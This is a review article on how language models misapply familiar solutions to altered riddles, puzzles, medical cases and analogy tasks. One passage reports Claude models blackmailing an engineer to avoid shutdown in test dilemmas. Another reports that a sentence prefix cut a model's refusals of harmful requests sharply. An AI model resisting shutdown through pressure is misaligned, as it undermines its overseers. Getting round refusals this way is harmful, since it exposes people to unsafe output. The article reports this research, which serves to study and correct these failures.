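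The main example in "Embers of Autoregression" is a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was shifted by 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct output was more probable. It decoded 51% of messages when the result was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When asked to put the words of a reversed sentence back in order, it succeeded 97% of the time if the correct output was probable and 53% if it was improbable.

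*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the prediction to a Bayesian analysis. By Bayes's rule, the probability of an answer given the input is proportional to how well the answer fits the input multiplied by how common the answer is. Suppose a model decodes a cipher imperfectly, so that an odd sentence seems to fit ten times better than a fluent one, but the fluent sentence is 1,000 times more common. The fluent sentence then comes out as 100 times more probable. Favouring common sentences is sensible when predicting text, but it can cause errors when decoding a cipher. A model could favour seven crossings over one for the same reason if it gives too little weight to the boat's size.

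Not all of these errors are misapplied solutions. GPT-4 correctly converted 328 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32), but failed when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. It answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The Fahrenheit formula would have given 622.4, so GPT-4 had not simply reused it, and the error shows only that it was worse at an unfamiliar calculation. In another test it counted 29 letters as 30, a much more common number in text, which looks more like a bias towards familiar answers.

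Training for reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained this way. The model did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tests, but its accuracy still varied with probability in the same way.

### Two early demonstrations

In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard training data, when the second sentence used only words from the first, it followed from the first about eight times as often as it didn't. The researchers wrote test pairs in which it didn't follow, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Models that scored well on ordinary test pairs mostly said that the second sentence followed in these pairs too. When the researchers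 added similar examples to the training data, the models did much better, so the original data were at least part of the cause.

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues found a similar problem in 2022 in an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still jump gaps and avoid enemies, but it used those skills to pursue the wrong goal. During training, "get the coin" and "run right" had earned the same reward, so no one could distinguish the two goals from the agent's score. The agent made the mistake less often when the researchers placed the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels.

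### Sentence patterns that stand in for topics

Modern language models can form such associations from grammar alone. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained models to complete pairs of related names, such as Paris and France. They gave each kind of relation its own sentence pattern, a fixed order of parts of speech. For countries, the training sentences said that one name "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the other. The wording was deliberately too vague to give a direct clue to the topic, but the pattern always matched one relation.

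The researchers started with OLMo-2, a family of openly available models that had already learned from ordinary text, and trained them further on 21,606 of these examples. They then tested each pair in its own pattern and in a pattern from another topic. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, gave these results:

| Test sentence | Pattern from the same topic | Pattern from another topic |
|---|---|---|
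| Wording used in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

In the first row, the names and the relation between them were the same in both columns, yet using a pattern from another topic more than halved the model's accuracy, which is closer to missed transfer. The antonym result is closer to misapplication, because the model gave the trained answer as often for antonyms as for synonyms, even though the antonyms changed the meaning of the sentence.

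Shaib and colleagues illustrate the effect with "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model still answered "France". This example seems unusual, because accuracy in the row for random words was low in both columns. The order of the parts of speech was rarely enough to get the expected answer unless the words made reasonable sense.

The shortcut could also affect safety. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When the researchers began each request with a phrase from a set of reasoning exercises that contained no refusals, the model refused only 2.5%. Phrases from mathematics exercises had mixed effects, and some increased refusals, so an unfamiliar pattern does not reliably reduce them.

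The evidence about commercial models is weaker. When the researchers used synonyms, GPT-4o judged the sentiment of tweets with 69% accuracy on familiar patterns and 36% on unfamiliar ones. But they could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the data in question, and they called this result speculative. They also classed a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording. A model that fails with the original wording will often fail with synonyms too, so this method would produce some gap even if the model used no shortcut.

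### Irrelevant words that steer the choice of strategy

A model can also learn to choose between whole methods based on something irrelevant. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, looked at training examples that show which method worked but not why the writer chose it. They call these choice points "forks in the road".

In the simplest experiment, each problem listed equations such as n = 10 and m = n + 12 and asked for the value of a target variable. Two chains of equations led away from the starting variable, and only one reached the target. The model solutions started with the first step of the correct chain and never showed how to find that chain by working back from the target.

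The researchers trained two small models on 6,400 such problems. With more training, the models became more likely to get a problem right on a single attempt. But the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed rose at first and then fell, because the models kept choosing the same chain. They were highly confident in their first step whether it was right or wrong. Reordering the equations, which has no effect on the answer, could change which chain they chose.

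The problem went away when each solution began with a line naming the variables that the target depended on and the chain this implied. After 16 passes through the training data, one of the models solved 93% of problems on a single attempt and nearly all of them within 32 attempts. The added line gave a reason, but it also made the model trace the chain in writing before choosing, so the extra working may account for some of the benefit.

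Nguyen and colleagues found similar behaviour in models trained on school mathematics problems, with half the solutions written in computer code and half in prose. When each training problem appeared with only one kind of solution, the models strongly favoured one method for each new problem. When every problem appeared with both kinds, they kept using both. Both training sets had the same proportion of code, but only in the first could the models learn to predict the method from features of the problem.

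The researchers then examined existing models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained on a mixture of direct solutions and solutions that include checks. They forced the models to begin their reasoning with a particular word. "Okay" usually led to long reasoning with checks, while "To" usually led to a short, direct solution. On arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, the models usually gave direct solutions, and making them start with "Okay" raised accuracy by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, checking made the results worse. One small model that began with "Okay" first gave Athens as the capital of Greece, then changed its answer to Thessaloniki as it kept reasoning.

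One of the arithmetic examples looks like a misapplied solution, though it is only a single example. The question was 66 + 50 in base 7, where the answer is 146. A model that took the direct route worked out the correct remainder and carry but then answered 116, which is what the familiar base 10 method gives. When it began with "Okay", it answered 146.

### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

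A model can solve hard problems almost perfectly and still fail an easy one that its training left out. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model learned from no human language, only from a million random starting boards, each followed by the moves a conventional algorithm used to solve it.

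The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new boards, nearly always with the same moves as the algorithm. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it could not have memorised the answers. When Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

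Random boards are almost never this easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. The training data almost certainly never showed a nearly solved board written out as the starting board. Every solution passes through nearly solved boards just before the end, but the model had to work out those positions from the long series of moves leading to them.

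The deciding condition here is how close the board is to the solution. In training, the right response to a starting board was always to begin a long solution, and the failure fits that habit well. Showing that it is misapplication in the strict sense would require checking whether the model's first moves would suit a scrambled board. The result also suggests why a larger model might struggle with a trivial version of a famous puzzle. People rarely write out trivial puzzles and their solutions, so the easy version may be less familiar.

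### What teaches a learner where a rule stops

Training on exceptions could help, but training data often contain few of them and rarely label them. Children face a similar problem when they learn verbs. A child who has heard "the water is boiling" and "Dad boiled some water" may say "Mom laughed the baby", meaning that Mom made the baby laugh. Children stop making such mistakes even though adults seldom correct them systematically.

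Children may learn that "Mom laughed the baby" is wrong from hearing adults say "Mom made the baby laugh" instead. Linguists call this preemption. In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) tested whether language models learn this way. They trained small models from scratch on about 26 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. For each of six verbs, they removed from the training data either the sentences of the "made the baby laugh" type or the same number of other sentences with that verb.

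If preemption were at work, removing sentences like "made the baby laugh" from the training data should have led the models to rate "laughed the baby" as more likely. For most of the verbs, they rated it as less likely. The researchers suggest that the models treated the two forms as related, because verbs such as "boil" allow both, so training on one form made the other more plausible. The effect that preemption predicts appeared only when the researchers removed such sentences for every verb, and it was weak. The data contained few of these sentences (99 for "laugh" and 15 for "smile"), so more data might produce a stronger effect. Models trained on the full data did rate "made the baby laugh" as more likely than "laughed the baby", so they had learned the restriction somehow.

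Grammar is very different from river puzzles, but the result raises a similar possibility for problem solving. A worked example of a plain solution may not teach a model that the trick solution is wrong for that problem. It might even strengthen the connection between the two solutions.

A model can also handle exceptions by storing them one by one. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) worked out mathematically when a learner can hold both a rule and a set of exceptions. Each input is a list of random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, a fixed rule sets its label by multiplying each number by a hidden weight and adding the results. The label is +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. With probability ε, the label is random. The learner must apply the rule to new inputs and remember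 the random labels.

A simple linear learner cannot both recover a rule and recall its exceptions well. Whatever improves one makes the other worse. Learners with many more adjustable weights can do both by using some of their capacity for the rule and the rest for the exceptions. The researchers found the same in an experiment with images, where the rule was to tell cats from dogs and the exceptions were cars with random labels. A four-layer network remembered the label of every car while still classifying new cats and dogs as well as it could.

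The exceptions in this model are random, so there is no condition a learner could discover that determines them, and a new car has no correct label. The work shows that a network can store exceptions without damaging the rule, but not that it can learn when the rule stops applying. This distinction matters when testing real models, because a model may answer a well-known altered riddle correctly only because that version was in its training data, and still fail a new alteration of the same kind.

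### Training on reasons

Explaining to a model why an answer is right may help more than giving it more examples of right answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from full-sized models, though it concerns ethical conduct instead of puzzles. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers tried several ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

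The researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 examples, similar to the tests, in which the AI resisted temptation. This cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then wrote new responses in which the AI also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, and the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a larger set of such examples, about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), lowered the rate to about 1%.

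A training set of only 3 million tokens did equally well, even though it looked quite different from the tests. In its examples, a person described a dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, so the AI itself had nothing to gain and no action to take. The model trained on this set also did better on a broader audit of behaviour than models trained on examples that resembled the tests. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases similar to the tests brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from the training examples it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

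Other findings point more directly to surface features. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on what is right. Most of the model's earlier safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the scenarios gave it tools. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to some of the training chats and varied the instructions that came with them, the model's behaviour in the scenarios improved faster, even though the tools were of no use in those chats.

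These experiments don't fully separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the examples' quality. As the last step in making the advice examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, even though the examples were still advice about dilemmas. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning, the decisions or both. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't fully explain why several of their methods work.

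The loss calculation suggests one way that including reasons in training examples could help. If an example gives only the answer "seven crossings", the model can predict it from the wording of the puzzle. If the solution says that the load is 290 kg and the boat carries 100 kg, and these figures vary from one example to the next, the model can't predict the text without using them. Each example then rewards attention to the deciding condition, even if the final answer is nearly always the same. This explanation would also fit the result with chains of equations, where the extra line named the variables that mattered. Neither group of researchers tested it.

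### From small models to large ones

Wang and colleagues trained 60 small models from scratch to compare the effects of removing different sentences for their six verbs. Doing the same with a leading commercial model would be too expensive, so most direct evidence about what causes shortcuts comes from small or artificial systems. The same basic pressure applies to large models, since pretraining also rewards them for reducing average loss.

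The size of the effect is much harder to carry over to large models. A failure rate from Bhatia's puzzle solver can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot fails an easy puzzle, because the chatbot has learned from far more varied text. If one item in 100 is an exception, a billion items contain ten million exceptions, and a large model has more capacity to learn from them. Many of the experiments also expose small models to one regularity unusually heavily. Shaib and colleagues tied each relation to a single sentence pattern, and Nguyen and colleagues trained on the same few thousand problems up to 16 times.

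Making models larger doesn't seem to solve the problem on its own, at least within the range of sizes researchers have tested. In the sentence-pattern experiment, switching to a pattern from another topic made scores fall by 51, 41 and 54 percentage points for the models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights, respectively. The largest of these is still small by current standards, and the researchers tested no models trained to reason at length. Reasoning gives a model another chance to notice the deciding condition. However, Nguyen and colleagues saw the same fall in coverage when they trained small models by rewarding correct answers, a common way to improve reasoning.

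All of these studies infer what a model relies on from its answers, which leaves open whether its internal signals represent a rule or only an association. Outsiders usually don't know what data commercial models were trained on, so they can't check how often the deciding condition varied. Developers could count how often a familiar kind of problem appears in the training data with its usual condition reversed, and see whether their models make fewer errors where such reversals are common.

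## Tests with altered versions of familiar problems

Outsiders can test a model without knowing what data it was trained on by giving it an altered version of a problem it has almost certainly seen. A model that solves the original and then gives the same answer to the altered version, where that answer is wrong, has probably misapplied a learned solution. Researchers have tried this with riddles, logic puzzles, medical cases and pictures. They have also changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, to test whether models fail to apply a learned solution that still works.

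### Riddles without the trick

In the most direct test of this kind, Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. Their original version of the cowboy riddle has a horse called Sunday, and the altered version has the cowboy leave on Monday. In another riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg remains in the basket (the last person took the basket too). Only five people take an egg in the altered version.

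The two versions of a riddle have nearly the same wording, so topic and format can't explain a difference in accuracy. Each model answered all 60 questions ten times in separate sessions, giving one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers, and a person who checked 240 of them agreed with most of its decisions.

The nine models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The researchers also tested 100 adults at Princeton University, who did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the genuine ones (50.5%). The table's last column gives each model's result on the memorisation test.

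| Model | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
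| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the genuine riddles and the worst on the altered ones. It looked for a trick in about 78% of its answers to the altered riddles, compared with about 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the other seven models did so in more than a third of its answers.

Memorisation explains part of this pattern, since models did worse on the altered versions of riddles they had memorised well. Models that could complete more of the riddles also solved more of the unaltered ones (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match). But although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each complete 43% of the riddles, their scores on the altered versions were 51 points apart. A model can store a riddle almost verbatim and still answer an altered version correctly. Fascendini and colleagues don't explain what Gemini 3.1 Pro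 did differently.

Because none of the models used a thinking mode, the scores describe quick answers, and the same models might do better with more time.

The comparison with people needs care because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, whereas the models had memorised many of the riddles. Someone who has never heard that the horse is called Sunday can't misapply that answer. A closer comparison would use people who know the originals well. Each person also saw three genuine and three altered riddles in a mixed order, so they could notice that some of the questions were straightforward, while the models saw one question at a time.

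Models that interpret images make a similar mistake. As Fascendini and colleagues recount, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed such models pictures that resembled famous optical illusions but contained no illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Ullman used lines that actually differed in length, but models still reported an illusion and gave the standard explanation for it.

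### Puzzles and longer reasoning

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested models that reason before answering. They turned 25 classic puzzles into 149 variants, many of them trivial. In one, a man can escape once he has four litres of water, and one of his jugs already holds exactly that much. The best models solved nearly all the original puzzles. On the variants, three human judges marked 60% of OpenAI o3's answers correct, 58% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 54% of Claude Sonnet 4's, 48% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, 46% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 30% of GPT-4o's.

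Reasoning seems to help some models much more than others. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but missed 25 that the older model solved. Each comparison is between two different models, so the gains may come partly from improvements other than reasoning. In tests with ReasoningTrap, a set of altered problems, models sometimes returned to the familiar solution while reasoning.

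Warnings help a little. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instructed models to read the problem twice, not to use memorised solutions or unstated assumptions, and to do a final check. Among five smaller open models, the gains ranged from 4.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 (from 30.9% to 35.6%) to 10.1 points for InternLM (from 26.8% to 36.9%). Luchins's warning, "Don't be blind", had a much larger effect on people solving his water jar problems, but the two results aren't closely comparable because his participants only had to drop a habit they had formed minutes earlier.

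The 149 variants come from only 25 puzzles, about six from each. A model with a strong memory of one puzzle may fail all its variants, so the scores are less certain than they would be with 149 unrelated puzzles.

### Medical questions

Medicine has stock answers too, because exam questions and textbooks repeatedly pair the same clues with the same diagnoses. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions in which the stock answer conflicts with the facts of the case. The test is called M-ARC, or mARC-QA in the published version.

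Some questions contain a familiar clue and a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. In one example, a patient takes a blood thinner, which would usually suggest a bleed in the brain, but the patient has no brain. Other questions give a test result near the usual threshold for treatment and a reason the threshold doesn't apply. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information, which is sometimes the right choice even though a treatment looks obvious.

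Five doctors averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 (50%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (50%) and o1 (48%). One question involved measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb. o1 followed the usual routine of rechecking a doubtful reading and proposed a special forehead cuff, which does not exist.

The researchers also measured the models' confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and checking how often the answers agreed. All four leading models were overconfident, meaning that their answers agreed more often than they were correct. Asking a model again is therefore a poor way to catch these errors, because it will often repeat the same wrong answer.

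M-ARC doesn't pair its questions with ordinary versions, so it can't show whether a model would have answered those correctly. Models' high scores on standard medical exams suggest that they often would have. In a later study, *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) gave M-ARC and other medical tests to 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and report a mean M-ARC score of 36.8%. Many of these models were small, so the mean is a poor measure of how far the best models have improved.

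In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of matched cases covering 49 diseases. They started with a patient's description of their symptoms and had a language model replace the few details that separated the right diagnosis from its closest alternative, so that the alternative became the right diagnosis. Their main measure is how often a model gave the altered case the same diagnosis as the original, counting only pairs in which it diagnosed the original correctly.

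| Model | First patient correct | Both patients correct | Same diagnosis repeated, when the first was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

When GPT-5 diagnosed the first patient correctly, it wrongly repeated that diagnosis for the second patient 52% of the time, switched to the correct one 29% of the time and named some other disease 19% of the time. Most of its errors on the second patient were therefore the kind that misapplying a learned solution would produce.

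GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had also helped to check the cases, along with DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of the three agreed that the altered details pointed to the new diagnosis. So models could often accept the right diagnosis when it was given to them, but frequently failed to produce it. Similarly, students in Gentner's experiments recalled stories that they then judged to be poor matches. However, accepting a suggested answer is easier than finding one, and models tend to agree with suggestions.

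These cases are less clear examples of misapplication than the riddles. The pairs aren't based on famous patients, so a repeated diagnosis may come from a general association between symptoms and diseases. Chen and colleagues also chose cases in which the two diseases were almost equally likely at the start, and the second patient keeps most of the first one's symptoms, so some of the repeated diagnoses may be defensible readings of mixed evidence. Four doctors reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%, but they rated the cases rather than diagnosing the patients unaided.

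### Are the altered questions fair?

Some altered questions are ambiguous, which makes failure rates look worse than they are. One of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles has three ants at the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance that two of them collide is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the expected answer is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, and one explained that it had read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". A person might well read it the same way, since nobody can randomly pick a direction that is already fixed.

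The marking was also strict, because the judges compared each answer only with the expected one and counted other plausible explanations as wrong. In another variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. The researchers rewrote 43 of their more open-ended variants to narrow the range of answers, though, and in this one they asked whether a frozen river or a bald dog was more likely.

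Fascendini and colleagues handled this better. They had planned to accept a single answer to each riddle, but found that some had other valid solutions, which they counted as correct in their main results. A model could get credit for saying that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday and that he left on a Monday. The models did worse on the altered riddles whether or not these answers counted. People answered 80.5% of the altered riddles correctly, so most of the riddles must have been clear enough.

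The doctors' 66% on M-ARC leaves more room for doubt about whether the questions are sound. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the five doctors answered wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those 20 and consistently wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have produced scattered answers. That may hold for vague wording, but a mistake in the answer key would make a good reasoner look consistently wrong. They also inspected those eight questions and found no systematic flaw. A specialist could still quibble with some items, since bleeding inside the skull, for instance, doesn't strictly require brain tissue.

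Another objection is that models are right to expect a trick, since they learned from the internet and nearly every riddle there has one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whether or not this expectation counts as rational, the models still fail to check if a question needs a trick.

A model can also be right to expect a trick in a question that sounds like a riddle, yet wrong to answer as if there is one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 9,900 of every 10,000 such questions contain a trick, and that only one in 1,000 of those trick questions also makes complete sense when read plainly. That leaves about 10 trick questions with a sensible plain reading. If all 100 questions without a trick make plain sense, then a question that makes plain sense is about ten times more likely to have no trick than to have one. One clear detail can therefore outweigh a strong expectation. A model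 that keeps looking for a trick after reading that the cowboy left on Monday is giving that detail too little weight.

A better defence of giving the famous answer is that, in conversation, a person who types an altered riddle may have misremembered the original and want its answer. The most helpful reply would answer the question as written and mention the better-known version. Fascendini and colleagues asked for one definitive answer, which left the models little room to do this. But the defence doesn't apply to practical questions, as when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash and a model recommends walking.

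### When only the numbers change

A model that relies on appearance should also miss real parallels. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested this with a question about how many sisters a girl's brother has. The girl, Alice, has some brothers and some sisters. The answer is one more than the number of sisters she has, because Alice is his sister too. If she has three brothers and six sisters, her brother has seven sisters.

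The researchers changed only the numbers in the problem, all of which were seven or less. The method and difficulty stayed the same, so a model that understood the method should have done about equally well on every version. GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never, across 60 attempts at each. It averaged 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3 Opus, whose scores also varied widely between versions. Many other models, including Llama 3 8B, scored close to zero on every version.

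Control questions about the same family and numbers ruled out several simple explanations. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total. Models handled these well, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them and work out that Alice is a girl, but they failed when they had to combine these steps to answer from her brother's perspective.

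Ambiguity can't easily explain the swings either. Half-siblings could make the original question unclear, but equally so for every set of numbers. The researchers also wrote a version about male and female friends, with an added sentence to remove any doubt, and the swings remained.

This is missed transfer, since a model fails to use a method that it has just used successfully on the same problem with other numbers. It is unclear why particular numbers should matter. A wrong method could give the right total for some numbers by luck, but the researchers read the responses and corrected for this in the weaker models. In the stronger models, correct answers generally came with correct reasoning.

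Training on a question can hide the weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after the Alice question became public, answered it almost perfectly. It did equally well when Bob replaced Alice, but its accuracy fell sharply on an unpublished version with both children. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original question had leaked into Claude's training data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original and found the same pattern. It scored almost perfectly on most versions of the original question but poorly on the version with both children. The experiment shows that leakage could produce this result, but not that it did so for Claude. It also means that an altered puzzle loses much of its value as a test once it becomes well known.

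Reasoning models did better, but not all did well. On the version about friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, and their scores again varied widely with the numbers used. A smaller model, Qwen 32B trained by DeepSeek on R1's reasoning, scored 94% on a standard test of competition mathematics but 0.3% on the friends question. o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% across three harder or less familiar versions, and their scores varied little, although the researchers couldn't rule out that these models had seen similar questions. The study used a handful of number combinations for each question, so it is stronger evidence that scores can vary widely with the numbers than of how common this is.

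### Do models transfer structure at all?

Despite these failures, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported evidence that language models can use the structure of a problem and don't only match it to similar text. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on several kinds of analogy. They invented one kind for the study, grids of digits in which the solver has to work out the rule and fill in the last entry, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers. It scored higher on average than 40 university students.

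GPT-3 also beat the student average on letter-string problems. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". GPT-3 did worse than students at choosing which of two stories shared the causes and effects of a third, especially when the stories had different characters and settings. GPT-4 did better on the stories in a preliminary test.

Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the tumour problem. Without the story of the general and the fortress, the model proposed injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. With the story, it proposed aiming several weak rays from different directions. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, it proposed the injection again. When they then told it to consider the earlier stories, it returned to the converging rays. Gick and Holyoak's students had shown the same pattern. But these were single demonstrations,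 and both the problem and the story are famous in psychology, so GPT-3's training data probably included discussions of the connection between them.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether the successes would hold up on unfamiliar versions of the same tasks. They used counterfactual tasks, as Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues had called them in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). These tasks keep the kind of problem but change an assumption that usually holds, such as by using base 9 for arithmetic. In the 2023 study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 mostly did better than chance on these tasks but worse than on the ordinary versions.

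For the letter strings, Lewis and Mitchell created alphabets in which some letters had swapped places. If "b" and "u" are swapped, part of the alphabet runs "q r s t b v". If "i j k l" becomes "i j k m", then "q r s t" should become "q r s b". A solver that answers "q r s u" would be misapplying the ordinary alphabet to a prompt that has replaced it.

People remained accurate on the simple problems with altered alphabets, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became much less accurate. On more complex problems, people and models both did poorly, even with the ordinary alphabet. In the digit grids, moving the missing entry away from the bottom right corner lowered the models' accuracy but not people's, while replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. The order of the options influenced the models' choices between stories, but not people's.

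Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy. To find the letter two places after another in a scrambled alphabet, a solver has to keep track of positions in a list, which language models do badly. When a later version of GPT-4 was allowed to write and run code, it used the code to look up the letters' positions and matched people's accuracy. Without code, it did significantly worse than people.

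The reply shows that GPT-4 could find the rule in many of these problems, but not that counting was the only obstacle. In the condition without code, the researchers told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With code, it usually wrote out its reasoning first, which might have helped by itself. The researchers also tested only 120 problems with code and asked again whenever the model declined to answer. Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, so counting is a less convincing explanation for errors on problems that need only a single step.

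Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, avoided familiar tasks. In one of their problems, "square" goes with "C C C", "rectangle" with "c c c" and "circle" with "C C", and the solver has to find what goes with "oval". The answer is "c c", because "rectangle" has the same letters as "square" but in lower case, and "oval" is related to "circle" in the same way. The best models matched people in several conditions. But the models did worse when a problem included an irrelevant line, such as one that pairs "pillow" with "A P", and they were more sensitive than people to the order of the lines.

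The two sides disagree more about how to describe the results than about the results themselves. Models from GPT-3 onwards could work out a relation in new material and apply it elsewhere, which simple copying can't explain. They did so less reliably than people when the layout was unusual, when irrelevant material was inserted, or when a familiar rule, such as the order of the alphabet, led to a different answer. A model can be able to use a problem's structure and still rely on its appearance when the two conflict.

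### Adapting to unfamiliar games

Most of this work on analogy used models now several generations old, and none of the studies of altered problems tested a model released since mid-2026. Newer models are much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%.

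By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Models that could only repeat learned solutions would not have made this much progress.

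Unlike an altered riddle, however, a new game doesn't closely resemble a famous problem with a stock answer, so the player has little to unlearn. The game also responds to every move, so a player who starts with the wrong idea soon sees it fail. A model asked about a cowboy leaving on Monday usually replies only once and gets no sign that it has answered a different riddle. Given their high scores on ARC-AGI-3, the newest models would probably also do better on altered problems, but only a test with altered problems could confirm it.

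## Tests that add and remove one deciding condition

One correct answer to an altered problem can't show whether the model used the deciding condition. For example, in a question that spread online in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Mastodon user put this question to four leading models, and all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

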